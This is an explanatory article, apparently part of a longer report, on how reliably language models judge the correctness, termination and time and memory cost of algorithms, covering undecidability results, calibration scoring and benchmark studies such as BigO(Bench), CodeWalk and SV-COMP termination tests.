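# How reliably language models judge the correctness, termination and cost of the algorithms they write

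## What it means to judge an algorithm, and how such judgements are scored

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output, such as a method for sorting names or finding the shortest route between two towns. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write algorithms on request. The code usually comes with claims that the algorithm gives the right answer, that it halts, and that the time or memory it needs grows at a stated rate as the input grows. Anyone who wants to use the code, or build a research result on it, has to decide how far to believe each claim.

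### The three claims

The simplest algorithm for checking whether a list contains the same number twice compares every entry with every other. On a list of n entries, it makes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten entries and 499,500 for a thousand. A claim about an algorithm's cost describes how a count like this grows with the size of the input.

*Input size* is the length of the input as written down. For a list, that is roughly the number of entries. For a single whole number, it is the number of digits. A primality test that tries every divisor up to the square root is therefore far slower than it looks, because two extra digits multiply its work by ten.

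The *worst case* is the input of a given size that takes the most steps. The duplicate search stops after one comparison on a list that begins 7, 7, but makes every possible comparison on a list without repeats. O'Connor (2023), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, defines the time complexity of a machine as the maximum number of steps it uses on any input of size n.

*Big-O* gives an upper limit on growth and ignores constant factors. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) defines f(n) = O(g(n)) to mean that there are a constant k > 0 and a size n₀ such that f(n) ≤ k·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, 3n² + 5n is O(n²) because it is at most 4n² from n = 5 onwards.

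*Big-Theta* also requires a matching lower limit, so f(n) = Θ(g(n)) when f(n) lies between two positive constant multiples of g(n) for all large n. The function 3n² + 5n is Θ(n²), since it never falls below 3n². It is also O(n³) but not Θ(n³).

If a model answers "O(n³)" for the duplicate search, its answer is true but of little use. Programmers commonly write O when they mean Θ, and a test of complexity judgement normally expects the tightest class.

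An algorithm is judged correct against a specification, which states the right output for each input. It is *partially correct* if every answer it returns is right, even if it runs forever on some inputs. For example, a binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, is partially correct if it always returns the right position when the item is present but loops forever when the item is missing. An algorithm is *totally correct* if it is partially correct and also halts on every allowed input. The binary search would be totally correct if it stopped and reported that the item was missing instead of looping.

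Claims about correctness, termination and running time are not independent. Total correctness includes *termination*, the property of halting on every allowed input. A worst-case running time also requires termination, since a program that runs forever on one input of size n has no maximum number of steps at that size. But a program can terminate and have a known running time without being correct. For example, a program that prints zero for every input halts immediately and has a running time that is easy to state exactly, but it is incorrect for almost every problem.

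### What no method can decide

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. No algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. If some algorithm H could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program p and does the opposite of what p would do when given its own text: D loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p would loop. Given its own text, D would then halt if and only if it loops forever, so H cannot exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the same argument in terms of the set of machines that halt on their own programs, and credits Alan Turing's 1936 paper. That credit is open to dispute, because *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) supports an earlier observation that the problem was named, and apparently first stated, in a 1958 book by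 Martin Davis.

Halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, from the source code alone, any property of the function a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. This covers partial correctness, for which *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the example "if the machine halts, its result is" the Fibonacci sequence. For any machine M, one can write a program that first runs M and then returns a wrong answer. This program is partially correct exactly when M never halts, because then it returns no answer at all. An algorithm that decided partial correctness would therefore also decide whether M halts, which is impossible. The same argument works for total correctness if the program returns the right answer after running M, because it is then totally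 correct exactly when M halts.

Rice's theorem does not settle the matter of cost. Two sorting programs can compute the same function at very different speeds, so running time is not a property of the function. A similar construction works all the same. Given a machine M that starts without input, write a program P that does the following on an input of size n:

1. It simulates M for n steps.
2. If M has halted by then, P wastes n² further steps and stops.
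3. If M has not halted, P stops at once.

If M never halts, P never reaches the wasteful branch and runs in linear time. If M halts after, say, a million steps, P wastes n² steps on every input of size a million or more, and its running time is quadratic. P runs in linear time exactly when M never halts, so a method that could always tell linear from quadratic programs would solve the halting problem. (The argument needs a machine that can simulate M and count steps at the same time without much overhead, which a Turing machine with several tapes can do.)

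P always halts, whatever M does, so a guarantee of termination does not make the cost any easier to determine. In *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, Sidles asked more generally whether an algorithm can decide if a machine guaranteed to run in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of n, runs in O(n^k) for a particular k. Emanuele Viola proved that no algorithm can. Gajser built on Viola's answer to show that no algorithm can tell which machines run in constant, polynomial or exponential time. In his version of the construction, the program loops forever at the point where P only wastes time.

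P also shows that timing a program can mislead. Someone who timed P on inputs of up to 900,000 entries would see a straight line and wrongly conclude that it is linear. Running a program can confirm that it halts on a particular input, but no test can confirm in the same way that its cost is polynomial. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, proved that having polynomial complexity is not even semi-decidable, which means that no procedure accepts all polynomial-time programs and no others.

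There are narrow exceptions. Gajser proved that an algorithm can check whether a single-tape machine stays within an explicit bound such as 3n + 2 steps. But single-tape machines that fast can recognise only the patterns that a device with a fixed, finite memory could. They cannot, for example, check that a string of zeros is followed by an equally long string of ones.

These theorems should worry someone who wants a verdict on a sorting routine very little. They rule out a single method that is right about every program, but they allow one that is right about nearly all the programs people write, or one that sometimes answers "unknown". Verification tools, which try to prove properties of code automatically, already work this way. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) describes them as approximating termination and sometimes failing to reach a verdict.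 The theorems also allow proofs about individual programs. In a properly written binary search, for example, the remaining range gets smaller at every step and cannot shrink below nothing, so the loop must end. A quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever is called a *ranking function*, and most everyday loops have an obvious one.

A decent compiler could catch the fault in a machine that is stuck in one state, rewriting the same symbol. Other machines are just as easy to write but much harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts when it finds one. For more than three centuries no mathematician could tell whether it halts, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and so showed that it does not. An algorithm from current research may be more like the Fermat machine,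 since its correctness or running time can depend on a mathematical statement that nobody has proved.

### Scoring a judgement that comes with a probability

A verdict given without a probability is either right or wrong, so a judge can be scored by the share of its verdicts that are right. Many judgements include a probability, such as "I am 80% sure that this works." A single outcome cannot show whether such a judgement is right, but the outcomes of many such judgements can show whether they are right in two separate respects.

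*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) explains it with weather forecasts: a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day has excellent calibration but no discrimination, because wet and dry days get the same forecast.

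Four numbers recur in studies of the subject.

- *Overconfidence* is the mean stated probability minus the *base rate*, the share of attempts that actually succeed.
- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the judgements into buckets by stated probability, takes the gap between mean stated probability and success rate in each bucket, and averages the gaps, giving fuller buckets more weight. Zero is best.
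- The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Zero is best here too.
- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

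Suppose a model writes ten algorithms and gives each an 80% chance of being correct, and four of them work. The mean stated probability is 0.80 and the base rate is 0.40, so overconfidence is 0.40. All ten judgements fall into one bucket with a gap of 0.40, so the ECE is also 0.40. Each of the four successes contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier total and each of the six failures contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 4.00, which divided by ten gives a Brier score of 0.40. These three figures agree only because every stated probability is 0.80. Since all the stated probabilities are equal, every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie, and AUROC is 0.5.

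If the model instead gives a probability of 40% each time, overconfidence and ECE drop to zero. The Brier score falls to 0.24, the average of four contributions of 0.36 and six of 0.16. AUROC stays at 0.5 because correct and incorrect algorithms get the same probability.

A third model gives 90% to each of the four algorithms that work and 70% to each of the six that fail.

| Stated probabilities | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
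|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the four that work, 70% for the six that fail | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |

The third model has the worst ECE, but it is easily the best for choosing which algorithms to keep, because a cut-off at 80% sorts them without a mistake. Its estimates are too high, which is fairly easy to correct. Spiess and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past judgements with known outcomes and uses it to adjust new ones. If the fitted curve rises, the ranking stays the same, so scaling can make the first model's estimates match the second's but can't make either model rank algorithms as well as the third.

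Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare, because a low score is easy to get when the base rate is near 0 or 1. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rain forest, where forecasting a 95% chance of rain every day scores well but takes no skill. The usual remedy is to compare the Brier score with r(1 − r), the score a judge would get by always stating the base rate r. The *skill score* is the improvement over this reference score, divided by the reference score. For the ten algorithms the reference is 0.24, so the three models have skill scores of about −0.67, 0 and −0.24. Even a good skill score can be small. Spiess and colleagues report that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

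All these measures assume we know which algorithms work. Most studies count an algorithm as working if its code passes a set of tests. Spiess and colleagues prefer tests to an exact match with a reference solution, which would reject correct code that is written differently. But they acknowledge that tests can be incomplete or wrong, and that the same code can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Passing such a benchmark is therefore weaker than total correctness, which covers every allowed input.

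### Whose code, and at what moment

Researchers have measured how well models judge correctness, termination and cost, but in settings that differ in ways the headline figures tend not to show.

In many studies, models judge code that others wrote. In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) had models predict the worst-case time and memory of programs that people had submitted to coding contests. Sultan and colleagues had them predict whether C programs from a software verification competition halt. Every model judges the same programs, so the scores are easy to compare, but they do not show how well a model would judge its own code.

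In other studies, the model judges its own code after writing it. Spiess and colleagues tried two ways of getting a probability that the code is correct. An intrinsic measure uses the probabilities that the model assigned to each token (a word or fragment of code) while writing, for instance their average. It measures how predictable the code was to the model, and buggy code can be predictable too. A reflective measure comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the task and its code and asks for a probability that the code is correct, or for a "true" or "false". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser sense of "own". There, a separate agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as opening files and searching code, reviewed the finished work. It was built on the same underlying model as the agent that had done the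 work, but had no memory of writing the code.

Finally, a model can predict its success before trying. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, an agent read the description of a programming task and looked through the existing code, without being able to change or run anything, and then estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would complete the task. There is no algorithm to inspect yet, so the estimate is about the difficulty of the task and the ability of the solver. It covers every solution the solver might produce, whereas a review afterwards covers only one.

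A good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. A model might find other people's bugs reliably but miss its own, if it misreads the problem during review the same way it did when writing the program. The base rate, meaning the share of programs that are correct, also differs between settings. Researchers set it when they choose other people's programs for a model to judge, but for the model's own programs it depends on how good the model is at the task. A model that always gives its programs an 80% chance of being correct is therefore overconfident by 0.40 on problems it solves four times in ten, and underconfident by 0.10 on problems it solves nine times in ten.

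## Judging time and memory cost

The following Python program removes duplicates from a list called `xs` and keeps the first copy of each item.

```python
out = []
for x in xs:
    if x not in out:
        out.append(x)
```

It takes quadratic time in the worst case, although its single loop makes it look linear. To evaluate `x not in out`, Python loops through `out`, comparing x with one item at a time until it finds a match or reaches the end. If all n items differ, this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, the same as the duplicate search in the previous section, or about 5 billion for a list of 100,000 items.

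The usual fix is to store the items already seen in a hash set, a container that uses an item's value to determine where to store it. A lookup in a hash set takes constant time on average, regardless of the set's size, so 100,000 items need about 100,000 lookups. Memory use grows linearly in both programs because either may have to hold all n items. Chambon and colleagues give a very similar example, `x in seen`, whose running time depends on whether another line in the program made `seen` a list or a set.

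A hash table operation that takes constant time on average can take longer on some inputs. CPython, the standard version of Python, uses a small integer as its own hash, so an adversary can choose integers that collide and make the loop quadratic. Since the loop is linear on typical inputs but quadratic in the worst case, whoever marks a model's answer has to decide which one to accept.

Counting loops is a poor way to judge the cost of a Python program, because the cost also depends on what each built-in operation does. A breadth-first search, which explores a network outwards from a starting point, should take O(n + m) steps on a network of n points and m links. If the program keeps its queue in an ordinary list and removes items from the front, the search takes O(n² + m), because each removal shifts all the remaining items. Building a long string one character at a time usually takes linear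 time, even though the code appears to copy the whole string at every step, because CPython can usually extend the string in place. If a second variable also points to the string at every step, CPython has to copy it each time and the loop becomes quadratic.

### Expert labels and measured labels

To score a model's estimates, researchers need programs whose complexity they already know. Baik, Hahn and colleagues (2024) built *CodeComplex* from 4,900 Java and 4,900 Python programs that had been submitted to the contest site Codeforces and had passed all its tests. Three expert annotators independently sorted the programs into seven classes (constant, logarithmic, linear, n log n, quadratic, cubic and exponential), then settled their disagreements by discussion. They also compared their labels with ChatGPT's and rechecked any program where the two differed.

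The annotators read the problem statement as well as the code, and sometimes the label depended on the statement. They labelled one program constant-time, although its loop over the words in the input looks linear, because the problem guarantees that the input has exactly three words. Baik and colleagues conclude that nobody could label such a program correctly from the code alone.

They also proposed a score that gives partial credit for answers close to the right class. The seven classes are numbered from 1 (constant) to 7 (exponential). Each answer gets max(1 − |p − r|/w, 0), where p is the predicted class, r is the right one, and w is the distance at which credit falls to zero. The score is the average over all answers. With w = 1, it equals ordinary accuracy. With w = 3, if the right answer is quadratic, "n log n" gets 2/3, "linear" gets 1/3 and "logarithmic" gets 0.

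This score wrongly treats every step between neighbouring classes as equally serious. For a list of 100,000 items, n log n is about 17 times as large as n, and mistaking it for linear rarely causes problems. But n² is about 6,000 times as large as n log n, so mistaking quadratic for n log n can make a program unusable.

Because expert annotation is slow, Chambon and colleagues used a five-step measurement process to label 1,190,250 Python solutions to 3,105 contest problems.

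1. *Split the input.* A contest program reads its input as one block of text. A language model writes a short parser for each problem, which separates the text into arguments such as a number and a list. Repeated attempts produced a working parser for 82% of the problems in the source collection.
2. *Enlarge it.* Starting from one example, the software generates bigger inputs, up to about 3,000 times the original size. It grows the arguments separately and together.
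3. *Run the program.* The software records the running time and the peak memory at each size. It repeats each run ten times and normally keeps the shortest time, since other activity on the computer can only slow a run down.
4. *Fit curves.* For each candidate class, the software finds the curve that comes closest to the measurements. It then picks the class with the smallest remaining error, with some preference for simple classes.
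5. *Combine the results.* By comparing the runs in which one argument grew with those in which several did, the software can tell a cost of n + m from a cost of n × m.

Suppose a program takes 1, 4 and 16 seconds on inputs of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 items. The best curve of the form a·n has a total squared error of about 19.2, and the best curve of the form a·n log n has an error of 13.3. A quadratic curve fits exactly, so the label is O(n²). You can check this by hand, since a quadratic program takes four times as long when the input doubles.

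Real measurements are noisy, and neighbouring complexity classes differ only slightly over a narrow range of input sizes, so it is important to test a wide range. Chambon and colleagues reproduced 96.6% of their published labels with a single run at each size over the full range. When they used ten runs at each size but limited the inputs to 32 times the original size, which took the same computing time, they reproduced only 44.4%.

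Even the full range covers only some inputs. If the generated lists repeated the same few values, the variable `out` in the duplicate-removal program would stay short and the program would appear to run in linear time. The software also doesn't deliberately generate integers that collide, so it would label the hash-set version linear. A measured label can therefore understate the worst case, for the same reason that a timing test would give the wrong result for program P in the previous section.

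Measured and expert labels also follow different conventions. Chambon and colleagues ignore the limits in the problem statement and let inputs grow as long as the program still runs, so they would probably call the three-word program linear. They also measure an integer's size by its value rather than its number of digits, which makes the primality test from the previous section look fast. A model can therefore reason correctly about a program and still be marked wrong because it used a different convention.

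### How far to trust the measured labels

The measured label matched the human reviewers' label for 84% of the 125 programs reviewed for time and 82% of the 125 reviewed for memory. The older project page, Meta's *Can LLMs Generate Code with Controlled Time and Space Complexity?*, gives 92% and 84%. These figures are rough because the samples are small, and the confidence interval for the 84% figure runs from 78% to 90%.

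If the human labels are right, a model that never made a mistake would score only about 84% on the time test, and a model that agrees with 64% of the measured labels could be right on anywhere from 48% to 80% of the programs. Label errors matter more when a model has to get several programs right at once. The time test has about two solutions for each problem, and if label errors are independent, both labels are right for only about 71% of problems (0.84 squared).

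In some of these disagreements, the measurement is right. The string-building loop is quadratic in a textbook analysis but linear when timed, and a programmer would rather know the timed result. The prompts told the models to take CPython's optimisations into account.

Chambon and colleagues argue that label errors lower every model's score without changing the ranking, because a wrong label is wrong for every model. They tested this by corrupting the labels. When they changed about 15% of the time labels at random, every model lost close to 14% of its score and no two of the ten models swapped places. When they instead moved time labels one class faster, two of the 45 pairs of models swapped. The memory rankings were less stable. Moving memory labels one class lower swapped 9 of 66 pairs, and it raised Llama 4 Scout's score because so many of that model's wrong answers had been one class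 too low.

This is good evidence that the time rankings are sound, but it does not make the scores more accurate estimates of how often a model is right. The simulated errors were also spread across programs regardless of what the code did. Real errors probably cluster on particular kinds of program, such as those where CPython differs from the textbook, and they would most lower the score of a model that had learned the textbook analysis well.

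### Judging programs that people wrote

Chambon and colleagues tested 14 models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025. They gave each model a contest problem and a human-written solution, told it to ignore any limits on the input size, and asked it to state the worst-case complexity without explanation. The time test had 640 solutions to 311 problems, and the memory test had 636 to 308.

The table below shows some of the results as percentages. "Single" is the share of individual answers that were right, averaged over the complexity classes of each problem and then over problems. "Fastest" counts only the solutions in the fastest class of each problem. "All" is the share of problems for which the model got every class right. The last column shows how often the model's own code passed the tests when it had no complexity target.

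| Model | Time: single | Time: fastest | Time: all | Memory: single | Memory: all | Own code correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer O(n) | 39.5 | 68.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 69.7 | 33.1 | 43.4 | 11.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.8 | 69.2 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 13.2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.3 | 70.5 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 15.1 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 63.1 | 74.5 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 80.0 |
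| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 64.2 | 75.4 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 10.4 | 70.1 |

Always answering O(n) gets 39.5% of the individual predictions of time complexity right, but it never gets a whole problem right, because every problem in the test has solutions in more than one complexity class. The best model on time, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, got 64.2% of individual predictions and 41.4% of whole problems right. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

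The whole-problem score is the more informative of the two. A model could answer "O(n)" for a famous problem because its standard solution is linear, without reading the code. This works well on the fastest solutions, where always answering "O(n)" scores 68.5% and four of the 14 models scored lower. It fails when the model has to distinguish a linear solution from a quadratic solution to the same problem.

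Models can do better than guess. In one published example, a program sorts the left and right ends of a set of line segments and then checks whether a certain pair is in a list. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B correctly answered O(n log n), reasoning that each sort takes O(n log n) time and that searching a Python list takes linear time. The same kind of search makes the duplicate-removal program slow, but here it runs only once, outside any loop, so it doesn't raise the overall bound.

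Skill at writing programs made little difference to how well models predicted running time. Nemotron-Ultra wrote correct code more than twice as often as Gemma 3 27B (80.0% against 37.7%), but was only 2.3 percentage points better at single time predictions. Fine-tuning on 20,000 labelled solutions also helped little, raising Llama 3.1 70B's score on whole problems from 33.8% to 36.5% for time and from 11.9% to 14.0% for memory.

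The models judged memory cost poorly. On single answers, 12 of the 14 models scored below the 45.4% that always answering O(n) would score. The best whole-problem score was 15.1%, from Qwen3 32B. Part of the difficulty is that the prompt only partly explains what the test counts, which is the peak memory a program uses beyond its input, including anything it prints. Chambon and colleagues think that reasoning models misunderstood this definition of extra memory. Depending on the model, 41% to 60% of the wrong answers were exactly one class too low. A typical case would be answering "constant" for a program whose memory grows with the input.

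The wording of the question affects the scores too. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model outside the main comparison, judged time complexity correctly on 40.3% of whole problems with the standard prompt and 39.9% with one that replaced big-O with big-Theta. It evidently treated big-O as the tightest class anyway, as programmers do. A prompt with ten steps of instructions cut its score to 31.8%, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. A simpler reason for some of the drop may be that one of the steps was to assume hash collisions, which makes many linear programs quadratic, while the labels came from inputs that rarely cause collisions. This can't fully explain the drop, because the same prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B from 33.7% to 36.1%.

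### Newer models

The Code World Model (CWM) is an open-weights model for research on world models of code, meaning learned models of what happens when a program runs. According to *CWM* (2025), the model had the best whole-problem score for time among the models compared and came second on the benchmark's public leaderboard. It did less well on memory. So a model built around code execution had some advantage in judging time, although a rank does not show how large the advantage was.

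*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi-K3 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on Python programs from the collection of Baik and colleagues, using the expert labels. The models had to pick one of the seven classes without running code and within 4,096 tokens. On 80 single programs, GPT-5.6-Sol got 68.8% right, Kimi-K3 63.8% and Qwen3.5-9B 53.8%.

These scores are close to the 64.2% of DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, but they don't show whether models have improved, because the programs, classes and labels are all different. With only 80 programs, the margin of error for GPT-5.6-Sol is about ten points either way, so its lead over Kimi-K3 could be luck.

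The test also has a flaw that probably lowers the scores. The prompt contained the code but no problem statement, and the annotators had used the problem statement to choose some of the labels. A model that saw only the code of the three-word program would have good reason to answer "linear", and the test would count that answer as wrong. The results cover only a quick look at the code, so they leave open how well the same models would do if they had the full problem statement and could time the program on larger and larger inputs.

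Fang and colleagues also joined programs into chains, where each program takes the previous one's output as input. This makes the cost harder to judge, because a program can pass on something much larger than it received. Suppose one program takes a number n and returns n² in a single step, and the next counts up to whatever number it receives. The first takes constant time and the second takes linear time, but the chain takes quadratic time. The researchers kept only chains whose overall class differed from that of their slowest program, so a model could not answer correctly just by giving the slowest program's class.

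| Programs in the chain | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 48.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 38.8% | 1.3% |

Almost all of Qwen3.5-9B's failures on chains came from running out of time or tokens before it answered, so its sharp drop in performance is little evidence about its judgement. The larger models stayed within the limits, and their performance declined gradually. Fang and colleagues attribute this decline to compounding errors, because a mistake about the size of one output spoils the analysis of everything after it.

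The larger models held up better than this explanation suggests. If GPT-5.6-Sol judged each program correctly 68.8% of the time and any mistake made the final answer wrong, it would get 33% of three-program chains and 2% of ten-program chains right. It got 57.5% and 35.0%. Many mistakes probably don't change the answer, because misjudging a step that uses little time or memory often leaves the overall class unchanged. But real software has many parts, and a model that misjudges 65% of ten-program chains is not a safe guide to how much time or memory a large program needs.

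### Writing a program with a given cost

Someone who asks a model for an algorithm usually cares how much time and memory the model's own code uses. Chambon and colleagues gave models a problem and asked for a solution with a target complexity, such as O(n log n). People had already solved each problem at its target complexity, so every target was achievable. A program succeeded only if it passed the tests and its measured complexity matched the target.

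Nemotron-Ultra scored highest on single targets, at 33.5%. The best score for meeting every target of a problem was 6.5%, from Qwen3 32B. QwQ 32B, tested separately, scored 8.3% with the standard prompt.

The 6.5% score for meeting every target mostly reflects failure to write slow programs on request. Qwen3 32B succeeded 43.5% of the time when the target was the fastest class for the problem, but only 15.1% of the time when the target was a slower class. Most problems in the test have about two classes, and the product of the two rates is 6.6%, almost the same as the score for meeting every target.

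Models that were better at programming tended to have a larger share of failures in which the program worked but was in the wrong complexity class. This share was 70% for Nemotron-Ultra, about 58% for Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, and 14% for Codestral 22B, which was much weaker at programming. In the remaining failures, the program did not pass the tests. When a model missed one of the slower targets, its program was faster than requested in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and slower in at most 12%.

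This is odd, because slowing a program down is easy. Sorting the input and throwing the result away turns a linear program into an n log n program, and adding a useless double loop makes it quadratic. The models hardly ever did either.

However, a linear program with a pointless sort might still be measured as linear. Python sorts with compiled code, which handles each item far faster than an ordinary Python loop does, and the measuring software drops any term that adds little to the total time. A pointless double loop would be hard to miss, so this limitation cannot explain the failures on quadratic targets.

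Chambon and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. Developers reward reasoning models for code that passes tests, and nobody rewards them for writing a correct program that is slower than necessary. The models would then have learned to search only for fast solutions, even though their training data included slower solutions to the same problems.

Several results fit this account. The errors lean heavily towards faster code. The researchers also report that reasoning models could recognise the slower classes of a problem when asked about them, so they did not lack the knowledge. For individual problems and classes, success at naming a solution's complexity correlated only weakly with success at writing the solution, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.26 in every model examined.

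Other results fit this explanation less well. If rewards during reasoning training were the main cause, non-reasoning models should have had much less trouble with slow targets. They did lose fewer percentage points, but they started from lower scores. Nemotron-Ultra fell from 51.8% on the fastest targets to 15.6% on slower ones, a relative loss of 70%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 25.7% to 9.8%, a relative loss of 62%, and Codestral 22B lost 59%. Whatever makes models favour fast code affects both kinds. The cause may simply be that most of the code they learned from was written to run fast.

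Fine-tuning gives another reason for doubt. After training on 20,000 human solutions labelled with their complexity classes, Llama 3.1 70B's score for meeting every target fell from 3.1% to 1.2%. This suggests that the model lacked more than practice, but the training taught it to imitate examples without rewarding it for hitting the target, and also made it worse at programming in general. A direct test would be to reward models for matching the requested class and see whether they learn to do it.

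The models may also have interpreted the request differently from the people who wrote it. A linear program is also O(n log n), because big-O is only an upper limit. This seems to be what happened in one published failure, where the problem was to remove one line segment from a set so that the remaining segments overlap as much as possible, and the target was O(n log n). Because there could be 300,000 segments, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B ruled out anything quadratic and looked for an O(n log n) solution. It then found a linear one, which tracks the largest left end and the smallest right end. The model had treated the target as an upper limit, as most programmers would, but its program counted as a failure even though it was correct and faster than requested.

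Misreading the request explains only some of QwQ 32B's failures. Asking for big-Theta, which rules out faster programs as well as slower ones, raised the share of problems on which the model met every target from 8.3% to 11.7%. The clearer request did not help Llama 3.3 70B, which went from 2.1% to 1.8%.

Extra attempts helped more than better wording. With ten tries at each target, Qwen3 32B met every target on 26.1% of problems, but someone still has to measure the ten programs to choose the right one. *CWM* reports that its model had the best scores in the paper's own comparison on all three measures of writing code to a time target, and that it again ranked second on the leaderboard.

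Most users don't mind a program that is faster than they asked for, but they do mind a slower one. Requests for the fastest class show how often that happens. When Nemotron-Ultra was asked for the fastest class, about 80% of its programs worked, but only about 65% of those working programs were measured to be in that class. Across 12 models, this share ranged from about 45% to 67%. Most of the rest were presumably slower, since the target was already the fastest class among the human solutions. Measurement errors inflate the number of misses. If the measuring software is wrong about 16% of models' programs, as it was with people's, its errors could account for nearly half of Nemotron-Ultra's misses.

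Neither this experiment nor that of Fang and colleagues had a model write a program freely and then state its cost, as models do in everyday use. A model may judge the cost of a program it has just written more accurately than it can write one to a required cost, since it can look at the finished code. But on this evidence, a user who asks for an O(n log n) program and receives working code has no good reason to assume that the code is O(n log n). Small tests will not reveal the difference, because with 100 items an n log n program and a quadratic one both finish almost instantly. With 300,000 items, the first needs roughly 5 million steps and the second needs 90 billion.

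## Judging whether a program halts

This loop subtracts 2 from a whole number x until x reaches 0.

```python
while x != 0:
    x = x - 2
```

If x starts at 10, the loop stops after five steps. If x starts at 7, it goes from 1 to −1, skips 0 and falls forever. If x starts even and non-negative, x/2 is a ranking function. It falls by 1 at every step and cannot drop below 0, so the loop must end. The loop runs forever exactly when the starting value of x is odd or negative.

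That answer assumes that x can be any whole number, as in Python. Some languages store x in 32 bits and wrap round from the lowest value to the highest. In those languages the loop also halts for negative even numbers, although it takes about two billion steps from −2.

You can show that a loop may run forever by giving one input, such as x = 1, and explaining why the loop never stops on it. Showing that a loop always halts takes an argument that covers every input. Running the program is a poor substitute for either. If x starts at a trillion, the loop above will still be running after an hour, though it eventually halts.

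### Verdicts on 2,328 C programs

No method can correctly judge, for every program, whether it halts. Sultan and colleagues measured how often language models judge correctly, using 2,328 C programs from the termination category of the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), a yearly contest between verification tools. Some of the programs come from real software, and others exist only to test a particular technique. Most read values that could be anything, and a program counts as halting only if it halts for all of them. By that standard, 34.4% of the programs do not halt.

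The researchers tested five models from 2024 and 2025. Four were reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, CWM and Qwen3-32B), and the fifth, GPT-4o, was not. Each model was shown a program's code and answered "halts", "can run forever" or "unknown". A model that answered "can run forever" also had to supply a *witness*, which is evidence that a separate program can use to check the verdict. Here the witness was a graph of the judged program's states, containing a cycle that could repeat forever.

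For comparison, Sultan and colleagues used the official results of the three best tools of 2025. PROTON, the winner, searches for a recurring loop state, which would prove that the program can run forever. If it finds none, it runs checks that can show that the program very likely halts. UAutomizer came second and AProVE third. SV-COMP's 2026 ranking has the same three tools in the same order.

The best models did very well when scored only on their verdicts. The researchers report an F1 score for each class of program, which is the harmonic mean of the share of a model's verdicts for that class that are correct and the share of programs in that class that the model identifies. With one answer per program, GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that halt and 0.97 for programs that can run forever, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96, and GPT-4o scored only 0.73 and 0.49. Always answering "halts"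 would score 0.79 for programs that halt. GPT-4o scored lower than that partly because F1 counts each "unknown" as a mistake.

### When "halts" is worth saying

The competition punishes wrong answers much more than F1 does. Beyer and Strejček (2025), who chair it, list the following points.

| Answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | +2 | −32 |
| "Can run forever" | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

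A wrong "halts" answer loses the most points because it lets a program that may freeze go into use. In the version of the scoring that Sultan and colleagues used, a correct "can run forever" answer earns its point only if the witness is valid, and otherwise scores zero.

If a program halts with probability p, answering "halts" earns 2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32 points on average, while "unknown" earns 0. So "halts" is worth answering only if p is above 32/34, or about 94%. A judge who answers "halts" when 90% sure loses an average of 1.4 points per program.

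The threshold for "can run forever" is also 94% if every witness is valid. If only 41% of the witnesses for correct verdicts pass the check, as happened with GPT-5, the threshold rises to 16/16.41, or 97.5%.

The models could not work this out because their prompt did not give the point values. It stated that wrong answers lose points, that a wrong "halts" loses the most, and that "unknown" is the better choice when in doubt.

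### What happened when the samples disagreed

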